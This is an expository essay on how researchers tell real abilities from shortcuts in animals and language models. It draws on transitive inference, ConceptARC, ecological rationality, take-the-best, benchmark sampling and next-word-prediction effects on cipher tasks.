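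Pigeons can switch between these strategies. In a 2008 experiment that Rane and colleagues also describe, pigeons memorised the answers to a matching task with 24 pictures but used a general rule when the task had more, up to 768. The number of pictures at which memorising stops being worthwhile presumably depends on the animal's memory. A language model can memorise far more than a pigeon, so a set of problems large enough to make a pigeon look for a rule may be much too small to make a model do the same.

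Removing one shortcut can also create another. In experiments published in 2000, Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge how many shapes a picture contained. If all the shapes are the same size, a picture with more of them also has more ink, so a monkey could succeed by comparing the amount of ink. Keeping the total area constant removes that clue, but then pictures with more shapes have smaller ones, and a monkey could compare their sizes. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of pictures, each blocking a different way of succeeding without judging number.

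### Morgan's canon

In the 1890s the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. Psychologists now call this rule Morgan's canon. It favours explaining Hans's answers by face-reading rather than arithmetic, and the chimpanzees' results by 17 discriminations rather than an idea of sameness.

A common objection to the canon is that it biases researchers towards attributing too little ability. When a higher and a lower ability explain the evidence equally well, the canon requires them to reject the higher one, even though nothing in the evidence counts against it. The lower explanation is also not always the simpler one. For example, seventeen rules for seventeen situations are in one sense more complicated than a single rule for all of them.

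Research on transitive inference, in which an animal that has learned that A beats B and B beats C chooses A over C, illustrates the difficulty. Allen (2006) notes that researchers have refined explanations based on conditioning to fit a simple laboratory task with five items, but it is unclear how well these explanations apply to primate groups, which may contain scores of individuals. The right explanation can differ even within a species. Drake University's *relational learning*, a laboratory's account of its research, reports that damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, impaired transitive choices only in pigeons that were not relying on how much reward each item had brought. Applying the canon to the whole species would have given the wrong explanation for some of the birds.

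Morgan's canon is therefore more useful for deciding what to test next than what to believe. If a lower explanation predicts that an animal will fail with new pictures and the animal succeeds, the higher explanation becomes more credible. There is also a publishing bias opposite to any bias the canon introduces. Mitchell cites a comparative psychologist's complaint that "killjoy explanations", which replace an exciting claim with a dull one, are harder to publish.

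### Transitive inference in language models

Rane and colleagues propose five principles for testing large language models, all taken from animal research. Testers should design controls as if they were trying to prove themselves wrong, and check that a success holds when the materials change. They should study how a system fails as well as how often. They should keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about its mechanism. They should also adapt the test to the system, as in species-fair testing, while noting the system's general limitations.

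The fourth principle has a precedent in biology. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, but nobody knows whether the adults are aware of what the pups know. Biologists call this "functional" teaching, which describes the behaviour without settling what causes it. Rane and colleagues suggest similarly using the term "functional theory of mind" when a language model passes tests of reasoning about what other people believe.

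They tested their principles on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In most of the tests, the model read a list of statements comparing neighbouring items in an order, such as animals from largest to smallest, and then had to compare items from anywhere in the order. The testers varied the items and switched between the word "bigger" and the sign ">".

| Test of GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short questions (A versus C, B versus D) | 100% |
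| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Trial-by-trial learning with unrelated words | 40% |

The trial-by-trial test copied the way researchers test animals. GPT-4o saw two words, chose one and then read whether it was correct. Seven words formed a hidden order, and the 60 training trials used only neighbouring words. The model learned each pair within three to five trials. It then had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as the second and the sixth. The testers left out the words at the ends of the order, because one had always been correct and the other always wrong. The model scored 40% on the new pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences.

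That conclusion goes further than the result supports. If A is the correct choice over B, and B over C, A is not necessarily correct over C, as it would be if the rule were to choose the bigger item. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about a similar task in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. Unless a system already knows that the relation is transitive, the new pairs have no definite right answer, so its choices show what it tends to assume more than what it can do.

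GPT-4o was also in a different position from an animal, even though the procedure was copied. An animal learns the training pairs through lasting changes in its brain, whereas GPT-4o's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed, and the model could draw on earlier trials only through the record in its prompt.

Geerts and colleagues show why this could matter. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in both ways. In the main experiments, the training questions compared only neighbouring items. Networks that learned one fixed order in their weights went on to make transitive inferences, with a pattern of errors like that of animals. Other networks had to read a new order from the prompt each time. They learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer, so they failed on new pairs, except some that included an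 item from the end of the order. These networks did make transitive inferences if their training included comparisons between items further apart, or if they had first practised working out linear relationships from examples. So a transformer can make transitive inferences from a prompt, but whether it does may depend on how it was trained.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. Geerts and colleagues told seven language models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, and to answer only yes or no. Every model except the smallest answered better with the number line than with the circle, and the number line helped most when the stated order disagreed with real sizes.

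*Tests of later models*

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 later models, all with downloadable weights. The prompts gave an order for familiar things, such as countries by population, that was true, reversed or shuffled. In 81 of the 110 combinations of model and subject matter, immediate answers were more accurate with the true order than with the reversed one. But in 98 of the combinations, accuracy on reversed orders rose when the model had more room to reason step by step.

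GPT-4o's 78% on reversed animals therefore looks more like interference from its knowledge of animals than like an inability to reason. People show this interference too. Russin and colleagues gave 99 people statements about which animals were heavier. People whose statements gave a shuffled order made more mistakes than those whose statements gave the true order, especially on questions where the statements contradicted the animals' real weights. We would not conclude from these mistakes that people cannot make transitive inferences.

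A system's mistakes also give a clue to how it reaches its answers. If it has learned each item's place in an order, it should find items that are far apart easier to compare. If it has to work through a chain of statements, it has more chances to go wrong on items that are far apart, because the chain between them is longer. In tests with 40 people, accuracy rose with distance for an order they had learned and fell with distance for a new one. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same two patterns. GPT-4o had done better on distant items in every version of the list test, even with random strings, so it may have handled new orders differently from most of the later models.

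In one model, Qwen3-32B, Russin and colleagues then erased the part of the internal representation that encoded a familiar order. The model got worse at recalling that order but could still reason its way to answers from a prompt. When they disabled 32 of its 4,096 attention heads (the components that pick out relevant parts of the text), its accuracy after reasoning fell but its recall hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the model has two separate ways of making these comparisons, and it resembles the evidence from the pigeons with brain damage.

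However, these tests showed the models all the relations at once, so they do not establish how later models would do in the trial-by-trial format. The 40% score is still a result for one model from 2024 in one format. Researchers could easily repeat the test, telling the model that the words have a fixed order and letting it reason before it answers. If the score rose sharply, the format probably caused the low score, but if later models still guessed, the case for a missing ability would be much stronger.

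### Right answers and unintended rules

Researchers can ask a system to state the rule it used instead of inferring its strategy from its mistakes. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

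They tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each puzzle was given either as an image or as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. The models had to give both the new grid and the rule. The researchers judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. They compared the models with people from an earlier study, who had worked from images. The figures below are for models that could write and run computer code.

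| Solver | Correct grids from text | Correct grids from images | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 19% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 27% (text) |
| People | not tested | 73% | 7% (images) |

o3 working from text did slightly better than people when only correct grids were counted, but its rules often had little to do with the concept. In one puzzle, the task was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two, although the designers had meant the digits only as labels. This rule fitted the examples, but Gemini's answer for the new grid was wrong. In another puzzle, the task was to give the colour in the middle. Claude found the rarest digits and picked the second smallest of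 them, which happened to give the right answer.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. Leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%, which is still well below the models'. A bigger problem is that people saw colours and had no digits to exploit. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with text. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version demonstrates humanlike abstraction, and their results do undermine it.

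Beger and colleagues rightly do not treat an unintended rule as a mistake, but it matters when it gives a different answer from the intended rule on a new puzzle. Claude, for instance, identified the lowest shape in a stack by looking for the colour that filled the smallest share of the area around it. That worked on the examples but would fail on similar puzzles where the lowest shape was denser. Puzzles on which the two rules give different answers would test which rule a model is using more directly than asking it for an explanation, just as trials with misleading plate sizes showed what cleaner fish had learned.

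A model's stated rule is imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer. The rules agreed with the models' grids in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model might produce an answer in one way and describe it in another. A wrong rule can also succeed by luck. One puzzle had only two plausible answers, so a solver that missed the concept would still be right about half the time. When the researchers gave each model 48 test grids three times, the stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases, so a model may have no settled strategy for a given puzzle.

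On the image puzzles, scores could understate what the models understood. O3 stated the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid on only 29%. For Gemini the figures were 24% and 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could understand the change and still draw the result wrongly. Scores also depended heavily on details unrelated to the reasoning, such as the answer format here and the harness on ARC-AGI-3. Claude scored 60% on text without code, but about 73% when the researchers accepted correct grids with stray brackets or commas.

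Beger and colleagues did not test models released after these three, so their percentages may not hold for current systems.

### Which controls can be automated

Mitchell, who also worked on the ConceptARC study, offers six principles for testing AI. Most overlap with those of Rane and colleagues, but she gives more attention to the researchers themselves. She says researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other systems, as when people mistake a monkey's expression of terror for a smile. They should also ask whether a score reflects competence or only performance, and value negative results, including failures to confirm their own ideas.

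Many of the necessary controls are easier to run on AI systems than on animals. A program can reword a question, change the names in it, shuffle the statements or repeat it a hundred times, and a model can begin each trial with no memory of the last. Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" When the puzzles used a made-up alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols in place of letters, people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. A program could generate thousands of such alphabets, or change which digit stands for which colour in ConceptARC.

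Testers can also give the same task to a system that lacks the feature they think is responsible for success. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues did this in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) for Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions that people made in psychology experiments. Its creators proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind, partly because it predicts people's choices well. On one standard decision task, other language models without that training, given only information about the task, matched people's behaviour about as closely as Centaur did. Success on that task is therefore weak evidence that Centaur's training made it work like a human mind.

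Automation helps less when nobody has thought of the right alternative explanation. Mitchell's example is a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. The infants usually reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that they preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, after the other puppet had pushed it down, the infants preferred that puppet. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants had no preference. The original study's lead author replied that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. But in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

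The original researchers ran several controls, including one for a preference for upward movement, but they left the bounce in place. A program that randomly varied the puppets' shapes and colours would probably have done the same. Someone first had to suspect that the bounce mattered. Similarly, a program can test any number of made-up alphabets only after someone has suspected that a model depends on the usual one, and it can disable parts of a network only after someone has said which parts might matter.

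An AI system could suggest such explanations as well as test them. But nobody can list every shortcut in advance, so Macphail's remark that there is no finite catalogue of contextual variables applies to successes as well as failures. How confident testers are that a system has an ability should depend on how many plausible shortcuts they have ruled out, and a thousand rewordings of the same question may rule out only one.

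## Ecological rationality: how well a strategy fits an environment

A shortcut that spoils a test can be a good strategy outside it. Cleaner fish that prefer larger plates in a test benefit from the same preference for size when they choose clients on the reef. Psychologists who study ecological rationality therefore judge a rule like "choose the larger one" by how well it exploits the structure of the environment where the decision-maker uses it.

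The idea owes much to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the decision-maker's ability to compute as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. If the two don't match closely, decisions will be poor, as Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000) explain in *Ecological rationality and its contents*. People with little time and limited memory can still decide well if their surroundings contain a pattern that a simple rule can use.

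### Coherence and success

Many economists and psychologists have instead judged decisions by their logical coherence. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The usual argument for this rule is that a trader could exploit anyone who breaks it. Suppose a person who owns C prefers B to C, A to B and C to A, and will pay a little to swap an item for one they prefer. They pay to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with C again and less money.

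Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, doubts that such losses matter much in practice. He and two colleagues found more than 100 studies of this kind of inconsistent preference, and none showed anyone repeatedly losing money because of it. Of more than 1,000 articles on a related inconsistency, only four tested whether it left people worse off. Gigerenzer accepts that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none, and four tests are too few to settle the matter. He also cites a study of 133 economists' beliefs about screening for prostate cancer. Economists with more coherent beliefs did not have more accurate ones, and the most consistent economist had the most false beliefs.

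Coherence still has some value. Someone who believes that Bonn is bigger than Heidelberg, Heidelberg bigger than Ulm and Ulm bigger than Bonn must be wrong at least once. But every belief in a coherent set can be wrong. Gigerenzer would use coherence as a standard only in what Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, called small worlds, where, as in a lottery, the decision-maker knows everything that could happen and what would follow. Savage's examples of situations outside small worlds were planning a picnic and playing chess, which has too many possible games for anyone to examine.

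Success also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as it did for the student choosing between two professors. In another example from Bullock and Todd, a peahen loses much more by accepting a poor mate than by overlooking a good one. A peahen that rejects too many suitors could therefore do better than one that makes fewer mistakes overall.

### The take-the-best rule

The best-known strategy in this research is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two options has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are features that tend to go with a higher value. In the simplest version, each option either has a cue or lacks it, and the rule has three steps.

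1. Look at the cues one at a time, in order of validity.
2. Stop at the first cue that one option has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the option that has it.

If no cue separates the options, the decision-maker guesses. A cue's validity is C/(C + W), where C and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives when it separates two options. A cue that is right in 9 of 10 such cases has a validity of 0.9.

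*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies the rule to homelessness in American cities. The table shows four of those cities, with the cues in order of validity from left to right. It leaves out the unemployment and poverty cues because each has the same value for all four.

| City | Homeless people per million | Rent control | Few vacant homes | Warmer than most | Little public housing |
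|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10,526 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chicago | 6,618 | no | yes | no | yes |
| New York | 5,024 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| New Orleans | 2,671 | no | no | yes | no |

Take-the-best needs only the first cue to compare Los Angeles with Chicago. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the rule moves on to vacant homes and correctly picks Chicago. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the last cue, which also gives the right answer. The rule wrongly picks New York over Chicago because New York has rent control, but it gets the other five of the six possible pairs right. Counting each city's cues would do no better, because New York has more of them than Chicago.

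### When one cue is enough

Whether take-the-best can safely ignore the remaining cues depends on how much each one matters. Suppose the true value of an option is the sum of the weights of the cues it has. Option X has only cue 1, and option Y has cues 2 and 3. Take-the-best stops at cue 1 and chooses X. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, this choice is right, because X is worth 4 and Y 3. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, it is wrong, because X is worth 3 and Y 4.

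In general, take-the-best cannot go wrong in this way if every cue outweighs all the later cues put together:

w_i > w_(i+1) + w_(i+2) + … + w_n, for every i from 1 to n − 1.

Weights that meet this condition are noncompensatory, since no combination of later cues can outweigh an earlier one. When take-the-best stops at a cue, the two options have tied on all the earlier ones, and the remaining cues together weigh too little to change the answer, even if they all favour the other option. Take-the-best therefore makes the same choice as a weighted sum of all the cues, provided that both rank the cues in the same order.

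The rule can also be right about a particular pair when the weights do not meet this condition. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 2, X has cues 1 and 3, and Y has only cue 2. X is worth 5 and Y is worth 2, so stopping at cue 1 gives the right answer. X would win under any positive weights that do not increase from one cue to the next, because its running count of cues is never behind: 1, 1 and 2 for X, against 0, 1 and 1 for Y. This is called cumulative dominance. A simpler case is plain dominance, in which one option has every cue that the other has and at least one more.

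These exceptions are important because counting only noncompensatory weights would understate how often take-the-best suits real environments. Gigerenzer and colleagues found such weights in only 4 of 20 real data sets. Özgür Şimşek instead examined individual pairs in 51 data sets from fields such as biology, business and medicine. Gigerenzer reports that in half of these data sets, at least one of the three conditions held for 90% or more of the pairs. When Şimşek reduced all the cues to yes or no, the 90% figure rose to 97%. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, point out that the mathematical results would matter little if these conditions were rare.

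Şimşek's figures show that looking at more cues would rarely change the choice, but the choice could still be wrong because both methods can make the same mistake, as they do with Chicago and New York.

### Why ignoring cues can improve predictions

Take-the-best takes less effort than more elaborate methods, and in one large comparison it was also more accurate. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, summarise tests on 20 data sets, with questions that ranged from house prices and professors' salaries to rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from part of the data and then made choices about the rest. The competitors included multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue and adds up the weighted cues, and Dawes's rule, which just counts the cues for and against. They also included Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but tries the cues in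 random order.

| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while the other methods lost four. It had overfitted, meaning that it had fitted chance patterns in the sample that did not hold in the new data.

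Statisticians explain this by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the distance between a method's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample of data to another. Noise is error that no method can remove. Leaving noise aside, a method's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose a simple method has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and a complex one has no bias and a variance of 9. The simple method's error is 5 and the complex one's is 9. With four times as much data, both variances might fall to a quarter. The errors would then be 4.25 and 2.25, so the complex method would be more accurate. The amount of data a system can learn from before it has to choose is therefore part of its niche.

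Take-the-best keeps variance low because it estimates only the order of the cues and ignores how they overlap. Searching for a better order can make its predictions worse. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test with nine cues to the population of German cities. The researchers tried all 362,880 possible orders and found the one that worked best on half of the cities. On the other half, the simple order by validity did better than this order.

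However, the comparison does not show that simple rules are generally best. A Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, predicted better than take-the-best on the same 20 problems by an average of at most three percentage points, though it took days of computing time. In the homelessness data, the researchers had also recorded five of the six cues only as above or below the median, which discarded detail that regression could have used.

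Collins presents a broader challenge in *In contrast to less-is-more claims, ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal*. Instead of ignoring a cue to stop it from adding variance, a method can give it a small weight and may still get some use out of it. Gigerenzer replies to doubts that take-the-best was tested against strong enough competitors by citing later tests in which it matched or beat sophisticated machine-learning methods. But these results all concern particular methods on particular kinds of data. They support the middle reading of niche-relativity for strategies, since the best strategy depends on the cues, the noise and the amount of data.

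### Representative sampling of test items

The choice of test questions can make a good strategy look bad, because how well a strategy works depends on the environment. For example, almost everyone answers incorrectly when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north. People presumably reason that the colder city is farther north, which is true for most pairs of cities but not for this one. Quiz-writers like such questions because they mislead people, and are unlikely to ask about Berlin and Rome, where the same reasoning gives the right answer. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experiments should instead use a representative sample of the situations people normally deal with.

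Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, used this idea to explain overconfidence. In the classic experiments, which Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) review, people answered general-knowledge questions and said how sure they were. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time.

According to the 1991 theory, people who do not know an answer rely on the best cue they can think of, and their confidence matches the cue's validity. One cue to the size of a West German city was whether it had a football team in the top league. When only one city in a pair had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who was 91% confident in this cue would therefore be well calibrated on randomly chosen pairs, but badly overconfident in a quiz made up of pairs in which the smaller city had the team.

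To test this, the researchers chose 25 of West Germany's 65 largest cities at random and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. Their average confidence on the general-knowledge questions was 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were right. On the city questions, their average confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of their answers were right, so they were not overconfident on these. Warning students about overconfidence did not reduce it, and neither did offering a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne. In a second experiment with 97 students, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on the city questions and by 14 to 16 on the general-knowledge questions.

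The students also estimated how many answers they had got right in each block of 50. They were off by only about one on the general-knowledge questions, but underestimated their score on the city questions by about nine. Apparently they had learned to expect trick questions in a quiz, and did not realise that the city questions had been drawn at random.

The city questions were also easier, which might explain the result. The researchers therefore picked 50 city questions that the students had found as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and overconfidence reappeared. This suggests that the subject of the questions did not cause the result, but it does not separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because picking questions that many people got wrong is also a way of selecting misleading ones.

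*Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* describes a later attempt to separate the two effects. The first experiment did not separate them, because two randomly drawn sets of questions turned out to be similarly difficult, contrary to the theory's prediction. German participants did almost as well on American cities, many of which they had never heard of, as on German ones. This result led to the idea that ignorance can itself be a cue, because a city someone has heard of is usually larger than one they haven't. A second experiment separated difficulty from sampling.

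Evidence from other kinds of judgement is mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh cues in representative and unrepresentative cases. Six found differences and three did not. In one of the six, livestock experts judging pigs for breeding used more cues when the pigs were unrepresentative.

The 1991 city questions were a random sample from a list rather than a sample of the comparisons that Germans had to make. The researchers gave every pair of cities an equal chance of being included, but people think about some cities more often than others.

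AI benchmark designers face the same problem when they choose questions. Suppose two systems each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly and miss none of the same questions. If the designers keep only the 20 questions the first system gets wrong, that system will score 0% and the second will score 100%. Real selection is rarely so extreme, but a benchmark built from one system's failures will tend to favour others.

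Hard or misleading questions are still useful for finding out how a system works, or for separating systems that would otherwise all score near 100%. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos make a similar distinction when they advise caution in judging people's rationality from tasks chosen because rival theories predict different results on them. They side with Gigerenzer in his long dispute with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky over how irrational people are. To estimate how well a system will do in use, benchmark designers need to specify the range of tasks they mean to cover, sample tasks according to how often they arise, and give more weight to serious mistakes. A benchmark for hospital staff and one for programmers could then correctly rank the same two systems in different orders.

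### Strategies learned from generated tasks

Researchers usually have to describe an environment by hand and then think of a strategy that might suit it. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to automate both steps in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*. They asked a language model, Claude 2, to invent everyday prediction problems by first naming quantities, such as calorie intake and body weight, and then producing numbers for them. They then trained separate neural networks on thousands of these problems. Each network predicted answers one at a time, using the earlier examples in the same problem. After training, its weights stayed fixed, but it could still learn a new problem from the examples it was shown.

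For decisions between two options, the researchers generated three sets of about 7,000 problems and trained a separate network on each. The prompt for one set required features to be listed in order of importance, and the prompt for another required features that all pointed towards a higher value. The prompt for the third had neither requirement.

The researchers measured how unequally each network weighted the features, on a scale where zero means all the weights are equal. The network trained on ranked features scored 0.34 and relied mostly on one of them, much like take-the-best. The one trained on features that pointed the same way scored 0.07 and weighted them almost equally, much like Dawes's rule. The third scored 0.18 and used a mixture of weights. In an earlier experiment, people had adopted the same three strategies when they knew the order of the features, their direction or neither.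 A single kind of network can therefore learn different strategies from different environments, without anyone programming them in.

That result did not depend on the language model, however, because networks trained on hand-designed problems developed the same strategies. The generated problems made more difference for predicting individual choices. The researchers' networks best explained the choices of an estimated 73% of people in an experiment with two features and 63% in one with four. In one experiment on learning categories, though, their lead over an older model was only 43% to 41%.

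It is also uncertain how natural the generated problems are. Jagadish and colleagues compared their problems about categories with 28 real data sets and found similar patterns, but they compared the three sets of decision problems only with one another. Language models learn from what people write, so the problems they generate may reflect how people think the world works more than how it actually works. The networks might then resemble people because they were trained on problems that reflect people's beliefs, not because both have adapted to the same environment. Training the same networks only on measured data would help distinguish these explanations. If they predicted people's choices just as well, the ecological explanation would be much stronger.

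### What selects the strategy

An animal that lives in a simple, stable environment may need only a few strategies, but people face many kinds of problem. If take-the-best suits some of them and a weighted sum suits others, people need a way to choose between the two. Critics have argued that this choice requires complex thinking that simple rules cannot provide.

Todd and colleagues reply that it could come from simple learning, in which people repeat whatever has worked before. They add that people would not need a new strategy for every problem, because one rule can work wherever the cues have a similar structure. For example, people can use take-the-best to compare cities or companies without changing its three steps.

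An experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, described by Gigerenzer and colleagues, supports this reply. Participants acted as bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues such as profitability. They got no feedback on the first 24 pairs, but were told the right answer after each later pair. Take-the-best gave the right answer in about 90% of cases for one group, and a weighted sum did so for the other. Over time, choices that fitted take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

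Choosing a strategy need not be complicated, but it may still be a general ability, since learning from feedback can help with many different problems. This view fits well with Galesic's suggestion that general intelligence might be the ability to pick the right tool for a problem.

The experiment also made the choice easy, because the participants learned the right answer at once and the environment stayed the same. People choosing a career or a treatment for a rare disease may get little feedback, and it may come too late to help. They have to work out what kind of problem they face before they know how well any strategy does, which is harder than repeating what worked last time.

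In *Attractivity Weighting*, Thorn and Schurz describe a method that makes predictions from a weighted average of the most successful cues. It often behaves like take-the-best but, unlike take-the-best, is mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single cue in the long run. This guarantee gives the method real but limited generality. The method may do badly while it is still learning, and it cannot find a good cue that nobody has given it, so it does not escape the no-free-lunch theorem.

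A system that chooses between strategies can be less accurate than a specialist that always uses the same one, even if the system usually chooses well. Suppose one strategy is right 90% of the time in environment A and 60% in environment B, and another strategy has the opposite results. A system that picks the better strategy nine times out of ten will be right 87% of the time in either environment, compared with 90% for that environment's specialist. If the two environments are equally common, the system does better overall, because each specialist averages 75%. But if 95% of the problems come from A, the specialist in A does better, with 88.5%.

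How useful it is to be general thus depends on how varied the environment is. Researchers can still measure the ability to choose strategies separately from skill with any one of them. They could give people or AI systems a series of problems like those of the bank consultants, change which cues matter without warning, and count the mistakes each makes before adjusting. A system that adjusted faster than others to many unfamiliar kinds of change could reasonably be called more general, even if a specialist outperformed it in every environment.

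## Describing the environment an AI system was trained and tested in

Assessing how well a strategy fits an environment requires describing that environment, and an AI system has three. Developers train it in the first, which consists of the examples it learns from and whatever they reward. Testers measure its performance in the second, usually a benchmark, and people use it in the third.

The environments in which an AI system is trained, tested and used can differ a great deal. A language model may learn mostly from web pages, take a test of school mathematics and then answer questions about a company's sales records. A low score may then reflect unfamiliar material, and even a fair score may not reliably predict how useful the model will be to the company.

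### Traces of next-word prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that the way to learn which tasks will be hard for a language model is to look at the problem it was trained to solve. They take this approach from cognitive science and illustrate it with Clark's nutcracker, a bird that remembers where it has buried seeds. For the language models of 2023, the main problem was autoregression, which means repeatedly predicting the next word in text from the internet.

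They predicted that this training would affect performance even on tasks where the likelihood of the wording should be irrelevant. Models would do better on tasks that are common on the internet than on rare tasks that are no more complicated, and better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text. The probability of the question would also matter, but less.

The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, the best output is the one with the highest value of

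P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how common the output is in general. A coded message has only one correct decoding, so a perfect decoder would give every other sentence a first factor of zero, and the second factor would make no difference. But suppose an imperfect decoder gives a first factor of 0.9 to the correct but unusual sentence and 0.1 to a wrong sentence that is 20 times as common. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' mistakes should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they do it.

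"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple mechanical procedure can solve. One task used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The most probable texts were ordinary sentences from a news site. Replacing some of their words with unlikely ones produced less probable texts, and shuffling the words of those produced the least probable.

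| Task for GPT-4 | Common task or probable text | Rare task or improbable text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-letter shift (probable or improbable answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words (probable or improbable answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Encode with a 13-letter shift (probable or improbable input) | 21% | 11% |
| Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
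| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, or apply a similar formula | 33% | 0% |

The size of the shift made an even bigger difference. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common in writing about ciphers, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of three, while a shift of two is rare. We would expect a person who could decode shifts of one and three to be able to decode a shift of two. GPT-4's wrong answers could still be fluent English. For example, it decoded a message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

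Two checks make the explanation more convincing. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so it is unlikely to have failed because it processes text in chunks and could not tell which letters a word contained. The gap also disappeared when two versions of a task were about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers about as well in descending order (80%) as in ascending order (82%).

The frequencies are estimates from public collections of web text, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. They also don't fully explain GPT-4's performance. A shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers in online forums, was by far the most common in that text, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three.

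McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible. Later results with GPT-4o support that caution. In Musawi and Lu (2025), *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, the model solved 64% of problems with a shift of three, 11% with six and 4% with nine when it had to give only the answer. When the prompt allowed it to write out the letters one by one, which it did when decoding, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% at the same shifts. Another version required it to write a table of letter substitutions before answering. Nearly all the tables were usable, and every usable one was correct, but it still solved only 10% of the problems with a shift of six. Apparently it could produce the substitutions but often failed to apply them.

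### Reasoning models and larger models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to reason through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

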